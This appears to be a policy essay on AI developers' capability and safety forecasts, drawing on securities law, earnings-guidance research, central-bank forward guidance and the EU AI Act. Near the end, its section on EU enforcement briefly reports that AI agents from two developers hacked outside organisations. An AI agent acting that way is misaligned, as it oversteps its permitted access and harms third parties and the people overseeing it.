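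Damages under Section 11 can be very large. Anthropic (2026) announced that it and its selling shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, or about $93.5 billion. If the price fell to $63 and all the original buyers still held their shares, they could claim at most $20 a share, or about $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce this by proving that part of the fall had causes other than the misstatement. If the shares stayed above $83, the buyers would have no damages to claim.

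The banks that sell the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated properly. Anthropic's 22 banks therefore had a strong financial reason to challenge unsupported statements in its prospectus as outside reviewers, whereas Anthropic grades its own safety roadmap.

Warnings still help a company outside the safe harbour. A bond prospectus for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino said the owners believed it would earn enough to pay its debts. It did not, and the bondholders sued. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected their case because the prospectus had warned in detail about that risk. General warnings that the future is uncertain give little protection.

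A warning can mislead investors if it describes something as a possibility after it has already happened. In 2021, the federal appeals court that covers California allowed investors to pursue such a claim against Google's parent, Alphabet. This legal risk gives a company a strong reason to make the kind of change Anthropic made on 2 November, when it went from warning that it might miss an acceleration to admitting that it had done so before. There is no public proof that this was Anthropic's reason, but an ordinary blog post wouldn't have put the company under the same pressure.

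### How courts treat opinions

Forecasts often begin with "we believe". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court explained how Section 11 applies to such statements. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks.

The Court decided that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But a company can still be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, if the opinion contains a false fact, or if the company misleads investors by leaving out facts about the opinion's basis. For example, investors who read that a company believes its conduct is lawful would normally assume that it has consulted a lawyer. If it hasn't, or if it knows that the government disagrees, the statement could mislead them.

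A company doesn't have to disclose every doubt, since investors know that opinions involve weighing conflicting evidence. An AI developer could probably leave out one researcher's scepticism, but probably not an internal forecast that put automated research years later than the published date. Greenblatt said he knew of only two people at Anthropic who expected powerful AI as early as the company's 2025 forecast did. That would be more awkward in a case about a prospectus than it was for a blog post.

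### The same sentence in three places

Suppose Anthropic's leaders want to say, "Our models will automate AI research by early 2027," but internally estimate the chance at 40%. Their legal position depends on where they say it.

| Where the sentence appears | What an investor would have to prove | Main protection for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A blog post before the listing | That Anthropic misled investors knowingly or recklessly, and that this caused a loss | The difficulty of proving intent and reliance |
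| The prospectus | That the statement was importantly false or misleading when the registration took effect | Specific warnings, or an honest opinion with a sound basis |
| An earnings call after the listing | The same as for the blog post, but with actual knowledge that the forecast was false | The safe harbour, if the speaker identifies the forecast and points to written warnings |

When a company is preparing to sell shares, US law restricts publicity, including blog posts, that could stir up demand before buyers have a prospectus. Anthropic's (2026) June announcement that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement was only a few sentences long, and was made under an SEC rule that limits what such notices may contain. An enthusiastic post about automated research at the same time would have been legally risky, even if it was sincere.

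In the prospectus, "will" is hard to defend when the company privately thinks failure is more likely. Changing the sentence to "we believe our models will" doesn't help, because the leaders don't believe it. "We estimate a 40% chance" would be honest and the most informative, but an investor's lawyers could compare that number with every internal email. "Our models may automate AI research" is the easiest to defend, but even "may" could mislead if the internal estimate were 95% or if the models had already done it.

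On an earnings call, the original sentence would be easier to defend. The executive could warn that the forecast might be wrong and refer listeners to the risks in the company's filings. To overcome those warnings, an investor would have to prove that the executive knew the forecast was false. So Anthropic has more legal freedom to publish forecasts now that it is listed than it had while selling its first shares.

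Anthropic's published timeline resembles the cautious versions. *When AI builds itself* traces how AI has changed the company's work and dates the stage in which agents could build and train their successors "20XX?". In March 2025 the company had expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Powerful AI and fully automated development are different milestones, but "20XX?" still gives readers less to plan around than the earlier forecast did.

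### Whether liability makes guidance more careful

The November amendments are the best evidence that liability helps. Within two weeks of the first filing, Anthropic had filled in the total it had left blank for its computing commitments, admitted that it had noticed a past acceleration late, and disclosed that it expected to cross a safety threshold. Its voluntary safety publications had not mentioned that expectation. The company may have been about to announce it anyway, since it had promised to publish more about acceleration soon.

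Liability also encourages companies to list so many risks that readers have little way to tell which ones the company takes most seriously. A long list protects a company better than a short one because it is more likely to include whatever goes wrong. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that risk warnings make up about 30% of the filing. Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

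Probabilities would help with that. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The warning she quotes from the prospectus refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without a number. The warning doesn't seem to have put buyers off. The day before the sale, Anthropic estimated in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it would sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 980 million at $83, not counting the banks' option to buy more.

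Some sceptics instead suspect that the warnings are promotional. IT之家 notes that a prospectus is also a sales document, and that hinting at self-improving AI could be a way to impress investors. That suspicion is reasonable for a company with $895 billion of bills to pay. But Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the figures in Anthropic's unredacted August risk report, which makes the hint hard to dismiss as invention.

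Evidence from finance suggests that removing liability wouldn't produce good forecasts either. In 2020 and 2021, many young companies went public by merging with a SPAC, a shell company whose shares were already listed, instead of making an ordinary initial public offering. Their lawyers generally assumed that the safe harbour covered these mergers. Electric vehicle makers that had sold almost nothing published precise revenue projections for years ahead, and several missed them by huge margins. In 2024 the SEC made the safe harbour unavailable to SPACs. Companies that chose this route were often riskier to begin with, so the law doesn't explain all of the misses.

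For AI, the more serious problem is that investors and the public need protection from different errors. Investors usually sue when a company promised too much and its share price fell, and rarely when a technology arrives early and makes the company more valuable. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer a capability forecast that is too low, like OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries". But governments may suffer more from a forecast that is too low than from one that is too high, because they will prepare too late.

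Investor lawsuits also do little for people who don't own shares. Chakravorti criticizes the prospectus for counting harm to other people only when it might become a cost to Anthropic. He maintains a register of 103 AI risks and found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harms to others. Such a statement would need its own enforcement, since a buyer of shares can't claim damages for a harm that leaves the share price unchanged.

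Shareholders have little other power over Anthropic's guidance. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the directors. Investors who think Anthropic has misled them can sell their shares or go to court, but they can't easily replace its leaders.

The prospectus gives Anthropic's investors little numerical guidance on growth. The company wrote that "we expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time" but didn't say how quickly. That is normal for a first offering, partly because the safe harbour for forecasts doesn't apply. Anthropic can now offer quarterly forecasts with more legal protection, though these can put pressure on managers.

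OpenAI may provide a clearer test. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that its own offering is expected next year. The company will then have to decide what to tell buyers about the automated researcher it wants by March 2028. If it keeps the date and adds a definition and a probability, liability will have improved the guidance. If it replaces the date with a warning that its research "may not succeed", the public will have learned more from the livestream than from the prospectus.

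## What earnings guidance and interest-rate guidance have done

Now that Anthropic is listed, its executives have to decide whether to forecast its profits each quarter, as many listed companies do. Economists have studied such forecasts and central banks' guidance on interest rates for decades. AI developers have published dated goals for only a few years, so most of the evidence on how guidance affects an institution over time comes from these two older practices.

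### How earnings guidance works

American listed companies report their profits every quarter. Before they do, executives may publish a forecast of earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares. Analysts at banks and brokers make their own forecasts, and the average of these is the consensus. If a company reports earnings even a cent or two below the consensus, its share price can fall sharply.

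Suppose Company Y has 100 million shares and has told investors to expect earnings of $1.00 a share. Three weeks before the quarter ends, its executives see that it is heading for 97 cents, so they need another $3 million to meet the guidance (ignoring tax). They could persuade analysts to lower their forecasts. They could use their discretion under accounting rules, for example by recording a sale this quarter that they could also have recorded next quarter. Or they could postpone $3 million of research. American accounting rules generally treat research spending as an immediate cost, so every dollar of research Company Y postpones adds a dollar to this quarter's profit, although the damage may not show for years.

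In *Short-Termism Is Harming the Economy* (2018), Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, and the investor Warren Buffett asked companies to give up quarterly earnings forecasts. Their main concern was that companies often hold back on technology, hiring and research to meet forecasts that commodity prices or even the weather can upset. They also partly blamed the pressure of short-term estimates for the fall in the number of American public companies. Earlier that year, Dimon had complained that companies had an incentive to fudge their numbers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buffett, Dimon make plea to halt quarterly guidance so management can think* (2018).

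Dimon and Buffett objected to frequent, precise forecasts of a number that a company only partly controls. They supported quarterly reports on past results, and they wanted companies to explain their long-term goals and publish measures that investors could check over time. An AI developer could follow their advice and still publish a goal for 2028.

Quarterly earnings guidance was already in decline when Warren Buffett and Jamie Dimon urged companies to stop giving it. Quartz's *Warren Buffett and Jamie Dimon are telling companies to quit giving quarterly forecasts* reports that the share of S&P 500 companies offering it fell from 36% in 2010 to 28% in 2017.

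### What executives say they would do

The best-known evidence for Dimon and Buffett's view comes from *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed senior finance executives in late 2003, by email and at a conference in New York, and received usable answers from 401 companies. They also interviewed 20 executives at length.

The survey asked what a company might do if it seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% of respondents said it would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said it would delay a new project, even at a small cost in value, and only 8% said it would change its accounting assumptions. Separately, 78% said they would give up some economic value to smooth earnings from quarter to quarter.

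Graham and colleagues also asked respondents about a hypothetical project with a 16% annual return and ordinary risk. The company's cost of capital was 12%, so it should take the project. But doing so would reduce this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. Analysts' consensus forecast was $1.90 a share, and the researchers varied how close the company's earnings were to that figure.

| Earnings without the project | Earnings with it | Average chance of taking it | Companies that give little or no guidance | Companies that give more guidance |
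|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 81% | 79% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 64% | 56% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 61% | 52% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 55% | 51% |

The project is equally good in every row, but respondents were much less likely to take it when it would make the company miss the consensus. Guidance seems to make this worse. Between the first two rows, the chance of taking the project falls by 23 percentage points at companies that guide more and by 17 points at those that give little or none, so most of the effect is present even without much guidance. A company that stops guiding still has two targets, because analysts will publish forecasts anyway and 85% of respondents said that earnings in the same quarter of the previous year were an important benchmark.

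In the interviews, executives said investors assume that any well-run company can find an extra cent or two of earnings, and so conclude that a company that misses its target has used up all its reserves. One compared a miss to seeing a cockroach, which makes people assume there are hundreds more behind the walls. Another said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Most interviewees therefore guided analysts to a figure they could beat, below their internal target. Many deplored the whole culture of guidance but often called it a necessary evil.

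Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, describe a prominent company that had four very valuable long-term projects and plenty of money. It took on only two because its finance chief worried about missing the next few quarters' targets. The researchers also asked executives to imagine telling investors that the company could have hit its target by cutting spending or adjusting its accounts but had chosen not to. None thought investors would believe this. That is discouraging for an AI developer that hopes to win respect by openly missing a safety date and explaining that the work wasn't good enough yet.

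Only about one in ten of the people the researchers approached responded to the survey, and what executives say about an imaginary quarter may differ from what they do in a real one. However, few executives would falsely claim they would waste their shareholders' money, so if the answers are biased, the true figures could well be higher.

### What guiding companies do

In *Earnings Guidance and Managerial Myopia*, Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang (2005) looked at companies' actual spending. They counted how often 989 American companies issued guidance over the 12 quarters from 2001 to 2003. Within each industry, they compared the third that issued it most often with the third that issued it least. The 309 frequent guiders gave guidance in almost ten of the quarters on average, and the 340 occasional guiders in about one.

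Companies that frequently issued earnings guidance spent 4.8% of their assets on research and development each year, compared with 6.3% for companies that issued it occasionally. The frequent issuers also tend to be larger and have more analysts following them, both of which could affect research spending. Adjusting for these differences shrank the gap to about 0.7% of assets, which still meant that frequent issuers spent over 10% less on research. Their profitability also grew more slowly.

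Companies that frequently gave earnings guidance met or beat analysts' final consensus forecast 86% of the time, compared with 75% for those that gave it occasionally. Against the consensus at the start of the quarter, the frequent group did slightly worse, at 50% compared with 53%. So their advantage came entirely from analysts changing their forecasts during the quarter. This could be harmless, because a company that expects a bad quarter should say so. It also fits what executives said about guiding analysts to a number the company can beat.

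Cheng and colleagues don't claim that guidance caused the lower spending. A chief executive who cares mostly about the next quarter might both guide often and neglect research, and would keep neglecting it even if guidance were banned. The gap was widest in health care, where frequent guiders spent 9% of assets on research and occasional guiders spent 24%. Part of that gap may come from young drug companies, which spend heavily on research and have no profits to forecast. In a later version, Cheng and Subramanyam (2010) report that the result holds after more tests for other explanations of this kind, and that frequent guiders both talk expectations down and cut research to meet forecasts.

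Call, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management*, found nearly the opposite for a different kind of manipulation. They studied accruals, the differences between the profit a company reports and the cash it receives. If Company Y delivers goods in March and the customer pays in May, the sale counts towards profit in March. Accruals are normal in accounting, but they require judgment, which managers can abuse. The researchers estimated the accruals that each company's business would normally produce and treated unusually large differences from that estimate, in either direction, as a sign of manipulation. They also ran a similar test on revenue.

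A study using data from 2001 to 2010 matched each company that issued a quarterly earnings forecast with one that didn't but seemed equally likely to, based on its size, performance, analyst coverage and other traits. Companies that issued forecasts showed 4.3% to 6.1% less earnings manipulation, depending on the measure. Those that had issued them in each of the last four quarters showed 10.9% to 14.5% less than companies that issued none. The pattern also held within individual companies before and after they started or stopped issuing forecasts.

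Call and colleagues suggest two reasons why companies that issue guidance might manipulate their earnings less. A company that has already told investors about a weak quarter has less need to disguise it. Investors can also monitor managers more closely when they have a forecast to compare with the results, which makes manipulation harder. Even among companies that were about to raise money, and so had a strong motive to look good, guidance either made no difference or was associated with less manipulation.

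### What happened to companies that stopped

*To Guide or Not to Guide?* (Houston, Lev and Tucker, 2010) found no appreciable increase in investment among companies that stopped giving quarterly earnings guidance. An increase would be expected if guidance made companies neglect the long term. The sample was 222 American companies that stopped guiding between 2002 and early 2005, mostly without announcing it, according to Lev's (2008) summary of the study. They stopped mainly because of poor performance, in the form of falling earnings, missed forecasts and weaker prospects.

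Investors also knew less after companies stopped giving earnings guidance. Analysts' forecasts became less accurate and further apart, and fewer analysts followed the companies. The working-paper version of *To Guide Or Not to Guide?* concludes that stopping helped neither the companies nor their investors.

Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal studied 76 companies that publicly announced between October 2000 and December 2004 that they were giving up quarterly guidance, according to a summary by Graham and colleagues. Several well-known companies, including Coca-Cola, had said they wanted to concentrate on the long term, but a weak share price and weak results better explained the decision for the average company in the study. Call and colleagues note that this research and that of Houston and colleagues found that the quality of information deteriorated after companies stopped giving guidance.

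Troubled companies are a poor test of the theory, because a company with falling profits may be unable to afford more research even if its executives now feel free to do it. But the studies show that stopping guidance can be a sign of bad news. If an AI developer stops publishing dates for its safety work and says it wants more flexibility, outsiders have some reason to ask whether the work is going badly.

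### Why the findings conflict

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because Cheng and colleagues measured research spending while Call and colleagues measured accounting choices, and a company can behave well on one and badly on the other. Graham and colleagues' interviews explain why it might. An auditor can challenge a company's accounting but can't readily challenge a decision to postpone a project. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, executives had particular reason to postpone projects rather than adjust the accounts.

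This can't be the whole explanation, because Call and colleagues measured business decisions too and still disagree with Cheng and colleagues. They report in a footnote that companies that issued guidance also showed less manipulation through business decisions, such as overproducing goods or cutting discretionary spending.

The harder problem is that companies choose whether to issue guidance. García Osma, Guillamón Saorín and Mercado (2022), in *Quarterly earnings guidance and real earnings management*, tried to get around this by studying companies that had lost an analyst to a brokerage's staff cuts. The loss had nothing to do with how the company was doing, but gave it a reason to issue more guidance to keep investors' attention. In this group, from 2003 to 2017, guidance reduced earnings manipulation through business decisions. Among the other companies, some tests linked guidance with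 more manipulation, as critics would expect.

The effects of guidance may depend on why a company gives it. A company that wants to inform investors might guide regularly, even when the news is bad, while one that wants to raise its share price might guide only when the news is good. García Osma and colleagues found problems among companies that guided infrequently, issued good news, or were under heavy pressure to deliver earnings. They acknowledge that their method doesn't fully rule out other explanations.

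It's also unclear how much companies manipulate quarterly earnings through business decisions. *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (2025) finds signs of manipulation through both accounting and business decisions in annual earnings, but only through accounting in quarterly earnings. If that is right, executives may cut research more to meet annual forecasts than quarterly ones, and Dimon and Buffett's concern about quarterly forecasts would apply better to annual ones.

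The studies are strong evidence that managers will sacrifice value to hit a public number, but much weaker evidence that publishing a forecast causes this, since the pressure exists without guidance and companies that stopped issuing guidance didn't invest more. Critics of AI forecasts who cite quarterly earnings are right about how managers behave under pressure but probably overestimate how much withholding forecasts would help.

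### Forecasting an action and promising it

Interest-rate guidance concerns the central bank's own future decisions, so it can be either a forecast or a promise. Campbell, Evans, Fisher and Justiniano named the two kinds in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012). Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and what the central bank will probably do in response. Odyssean guidance commits the bank to an action in advance, and is named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

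The same announcement can have opposite effects depending on whether people take it as a forecast or a promise. Suppose a central bank says that rates will stay near zero for three years. If people hear a forecast, they learn that the bank expects a long slump, and they may save more and spend less. If they hear a promise to keep rates low even after the economy recovers, they expect cheap borrowing in good times and may spend more now. The promise is useful only because the bank would normally raise rates after a recovery to prevent inflation, which is also why it will be tempted to break the promise.

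Campbell and colleagues found that when the US Federal Reserve unexpectedly signalled higher interest rates, private forecasters tended to expect less unemployment, even though higher rates normally slow the economy and increase unemployment. The forecasters seem to have concluded that the Federal Reserve had seen good news about the economy, and so treated its statements at least partly as Delphic.

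Readers of an AI developer's announcement face the same ambiguity. If Lab X says that it won't release its next model until 2028, rivals could conclude that the model isn't working yet, or that Lab X has a working model and is holding it back for safety. Rivals who think the model isn't working have more reason to hurry and take the lead, while those who think Lab X is holding it back might find it easier to slow down too. Lab X could avoid much of the confusion by publishing both what it expects to be able to do and what it promises not to do.

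### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

On 7 August 2013, a few weeks after Mark Carney became its governor, the Bank of England said it intended to keep its main interest rate at 0.5% at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, fell to 7%. The guidance would no longer apply if the Bank thought inflation was likely to be 2.5% or more in 18 to 24 months' time, if the public's expectations of inflation rose too far, or if low rates threatened the stability of the financial system.

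In 2013 the Bank of England expected unemployment to take about three years, until 2016, to fall to 7%. That November it brought the expected date forward by a year or more. Official figures published in January 2014 showed unemployment at 7.1%, and figures published in April showed 6.9% for the three months to February, about half a year after the original forecast.

The Bank had misjudged productivity, meaning how much each worker produces. It had expected companies to get more out of their existing staff as demand recovered, but productivity stayed weak, so companies hired more people instead. The economy also grew faster than the Bank had forecast.

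The Bank had said it would reconsider interest rates when unemployment fell to 7%, but hadn't promised to raise them then. In February 2014, with unemployment almost at that threshold, it replaced the guidance with a looser description of the economy's spare capacity and a statement that any rate rises would be gradual. It kept the rate at 0.5% until August 2016, then cut it.

Businesses that took the Bank of England's guidance to mean that rates would stay low until about 2016 were right, although the forecast behind that date was badly wrong. The Bank had never said that rates would rise when unemployment reached 7%, and businesses that expected this were wrong. The Bank was using unemployment to estimate how far the economy could grow before inflation rose, and it dropped the measure when it stopped being a good guide. This was good policy, but it made the Bank somewhat less credible.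 After further mixed signals about when rates would rise, the member of parliament Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend" in June 2014.

AI developers that use capability thresholds should expect the same problem. A test score or speed-up figure is only a proxy for danger. A model may reach the threshold much earlier than expected without being as dangerous as the developer had assumed, or become dangerous without reaching it. The developer will then have a good reason to change the threshold, but outsiders could reasonably be suspicious of the change. The Bank had one advantage, which was that an independent statistics office measured unemployment, so nobody could accuse the Bank of deciding for itself whether the rate had reached 7%. AI developers usually decide for themselves whether their models have reached a threshold.

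### Australia's "2024 at the earliest"

The Reserve Bank of Australia had a worse experience. In November 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it cut its interest rate to 0.1% and said it didn't expect to raise it for at least three years. From early 2021 it said it wouldn't raise the rate until inflation was sustainably between 2% and 3%, which it didn't expect until "2024 at the earliest". The commitment therefore depended on inflation, and the date was only a forecast of when that condition would be met.

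The Reserve Bank also backed the forecast with money. It bought government bonds to hold the interest rate on three-year government debt at a target of 0.1%, the level at which it expected to keep its own rate until 2024. In late October 2021, after higher inflation figures, investors stopped believing that the bank's rate would stay that low for so long. The Reserve Bank stopped defending the target, the market rate jumped, and on 2 November the bank formally abandoned the policy. It raised its main rate on 3 May 2022, and by that December the rate was 3.1%.

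In November 2020 the Reserve Bank forecast that unemployment would be about 6% at the end of 2022 and that underlying inflation, which leaves out the most extreme price changes, would be about 1.5% for that year. Unemployment turned out to be 3.5% and underlying inflation 6.9%. The condition for raising rates was therefore met about two years early and, strictly speaking, the Reserve Bank kept its commitment.

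Many Australians had taken out mortgages on the understanding that the Reserve Bank wouldn't raise interest rates before 2024. A household with a variable-rate loan of A$500,000 would pay about A$15,000 more interest a year if rates rose three percentage points and its lender passed on the full increase. In November 2022 the bank's governor, Philip Lowe, told a parliamentary committee he was sorry that people had acted on what the bank had said and were now in a position they didn't want to be in.

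In its *Review of the Approach to Forward Guidance* (2022), published that month, the Reserve Bank said it thought the guidance had helped to lower borrowing costs when the economy badly needed support, but that the public had paid much more attention to the date than to the condition. The Reserve Bank had also focused on the danger of giving too little support in a severe downturn, and hadn't thought enough about what would happen to its guidance if the economy recovered quickly. It decided that it wouldn't always give guidance in future. When it did, it would generally emphasise conditions and flexibility, and would consider a wider range of scenarios. An earlier review of the bond target described the exit as disorderly and damaging to the Reserve Bank's reputation.

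Giving an expected date along with a condition seems like a good way to get the advantages of both, but the Australian case shows that people may remember only the date. Similarly, though on a smaller scale, listeners took OpenAI's target for its research intern to be a prediction.

A forecast with probabilities would have been harder to misread. The Reserve Bank could have said, to use invented numbers, "We think there is a 60% chance that rates will stay here until 2024, but a 15% chance that they will rise by the end of 2022." A borrower who heard that would have had a reason to check whether they could afford a higher rate. The Reserve Bank might have given an early rise an even lower probability, but it would have had to consider the possibility.

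### What carries over to AI developers

A central bank sets the interest rate it gives guidance on. The Reserve Bank of Australia could have kept its rate at 0.1% until 2024 if it had been willing to accept even higher inflation. It raised the rate earlier because waiting would have done more harm. An AI developer has as much control over its spending, its release dates and whether it starts a training run. It can make Odyssean promises about these, which commit it to a course of action, but it will have a reason to break them when it has a valuable model ready to sell.

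A developer has much less control over what its models can do. It can usually prevent an ability from arriving early by not training the model, but it can't guarantee that an ability will arrive on time, and it doesn't control its competitors. Capability forecasts are therefore mostly Delphic. Safety milestones are in between, because some depend on solving research problems.

Both central banks based their guidance on rates on forecasts of unemployment, productivity and inflation, which they didn't control, and those forecasts failed first. A developer that promises safeguards "by 2028" because it expects a dangerous ability in 2029 depends on a forecast in the same way. The Australian review suggests a simple precaution, which is to publish, along with the date, a plan for what the developer will do if the ability arrives two years early.

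A different advantage of earnings guidance over AI guidance is that everybody agrees on how to judge whether a forecast was met. Accounting rules define profit, auditors check the annual accounts, and the result arrives within weeks. Executives can still manipulate the number, but only within limits. Nobody audits whether an AI system counts as a research intern or whether a safety goal is "broadly achieved", so developers have more room to choose a convenient interpretation than the executives in Graham and colleagues' survey.

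The executives mostly cut research rather than manipulate their accounts, because auditors couldn't question research cuts. Strict outside audits of AI milestones would help, but a developer might similarly meet its dated safety goals by taking staff from safety work that has no date, such as open-ended alignment research. An auditor could guard against this by also checking how many people and how much computing power the developer devotes to safety overall.

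The penalties also differ. A company that misses an earnings forecast by a cent a share can lose billions in market value, and an executive can lose their job, so executives are willing to waste money to avoid a miss. An AI developer that misses a safety date mostly suffers bad publicity. The earnings studies therefore probably exaggerate how hard developers will work today to game their safety dates, and also to meet them. Developers would have more reason to do both if investors or regulators began to punish missed dates severely.

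Houston and colleagues write in an article for general readers that companies' own guidance was more accurate than analysts' forecasts in 70% of cases. But a company that forecasts its quarterly profit is often already partway through the quarter and can see its own sales. An AI developer has a similar advantage when it describes a model that it is already training. That advantage is much smaller when it predicts what AI will do in three years, because the methods that matter may not exist yet. The earnings evidence therefore supports giving governments a few months' notice of a new model more than it supports publishing dates for powerful AI.

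One finding seems likely to apply to AI despite these differences, because it concerns the audience more than the company. When companies stopped giving guidance, analysts kept forecasting, but less accurately. Governments, investors and rivals will also form expectations about AI whether or not developers publish anything. Some executives whose earnings were too unstable to forecast stopped giving a number and instead explained the assumptions behind their business, so that analysts could make their own estimates. A developer that doesn't trust its own dates could do the same by publishing its rate of progress, as Google DeepMind has.

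The comparison also gives a reason to prefer regular updates to occasional dramatic announcements. Call and colleagues found the least manipulation among companies that guided every quarter, and García Osma and colleagues found problems among those that guided rarely. Companies that guide regularly may simply be better run. But a developer that updates its forecast every quarter has to publish bad news along with good, and can correct a date in small steps before anyone has relied on it for long. The Bank of England published new forecasts every three months, so people could see the expected date moving. Anthropic's log of changes to its safety roadmap works similarly.

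## Forecasts given to regulators

Central banks publish their guidance for everyone, and American securities rules generally stop listed companies from giving forecasts to favoured investors first. An AI developer could instead give its forecasts to a government in confidence. The government could then prepare without alerting the company's rivals, but the public would have to trust officials to use the information well. The European Union already asks developers for such forecasts. California and New York also ask for advance information, but not for dates.

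### What the EU asks developers to estimate

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning serious harm on a large scale. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to meet these duties. Its rules on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) require companies that sign to define tiers for the main risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The tiers, which work much like capability thresholds, must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.

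For each of these risks, the company then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It can also use surveys and forecasts produced jointly with other companies.

Lab X might estimate a 10% chance of passing its next cyber tier by June 2027, a 50% chance by March 2028 and a 90% chance by the end of 2029. The Code also allows it to write only "between 2027 and 2029". But an official reading that range couldn't tell how likely 2027 was, and so wouldn't know whether to hire staff now.

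Joint forecasts can also obscure the earliest estimate. Suppose five companies expect to reach similar tiers in 2027, 2029, 2029, 2030 and 2031. The median is 2029, but the government most needs to know about the company that expects 2027. That company still has to give an estimate for its own models, but it could rely heavily on the group's figure to look less alarming.

A company that can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable has to take measures to keep the risk acceptable before proceeding. This gives a forecast to regulators more force than one in a blog post, but it also gives the company a reason to predict a later date.

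Signatories also provide a shorter-range outlook when they release a model, in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report describes how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ in ability and behaviour, and what new safeguards it plans. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months. Over that period a developer mostly knows what it is training, so this outlook is likely to be more accurate than the estimates for higher tiers.

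The AI Office receives far more information than the public. A company must give the Office its full safety policy, including the timeline estimates, within five business days of approving the policy. The Office also receives the model report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public receives only summaries, and only if they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies can remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries, and a company could easily describe the date of its next big advance as commercially sensitive.

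Samwald and colleagues also included a principle that information about future developments is "subject to change". The estimates are therefore forecasts rather than commitments, and a company doesn't breach the Code merely because a date proves wrong.

### Notice of large training runs

The AI Act also requires companies to notify the European Commission about some models, whether or not they have signed the Code. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, a company must give notice within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the condition if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's guidelines extend the duty to the planning phase, because companies allocate computing power well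 before they train a large model.

A leading developer can have little doubt that it will cross the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. Suppose Lab X has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and pass 10²⁵ in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. Every serious training run at such a company will cross the threshold.

Officials therefore learn from the notice that another large model is coming, but little about how dangerous it will be. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notice includes the estimated computing power and how it was calculated. This information is more useful alongside the Code's timeline estimates. If Lab X gives notice of a training run ten times larger than its last one but expects to stay below the next tier until 2030, the AI Office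 can ask the lab to explain its estimate.

The European Commission has to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The EU AI Act doesn't require it to publish the notices developers send it about their models, so the public may learn of a model much later than officials do.

### Who signed and what enforcement has shown

The Code had 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Many of them won't have to make these forecasts. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about five to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules.

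xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that contains the forecasts, according to the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign. It still has to obey the Act, but companies can show that they comply by "alternative adequate means", as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Those means needn't include an estimate of when its models will reach a higher tier.

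The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission first used them to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the safety questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of, how outsiders evaluate them, and how companies monitor their use. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations that summer, had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient.

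In early December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

None of the reported questions was about timelines, so four months of enforcement have produced no public evidence that the forecasts are accurate or that officials have used them. The AI Office does follow the subject. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office presented an advisory group with a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

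The investigations may settle a dispute over whether the Act covers the testing of unreleased models. The Act exempts research, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exemption includes such testing. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its large pretraining run. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could receive an accurate warning about a model in a forecast and still have little power over the model until the company put it on the market.

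### What California and New York require

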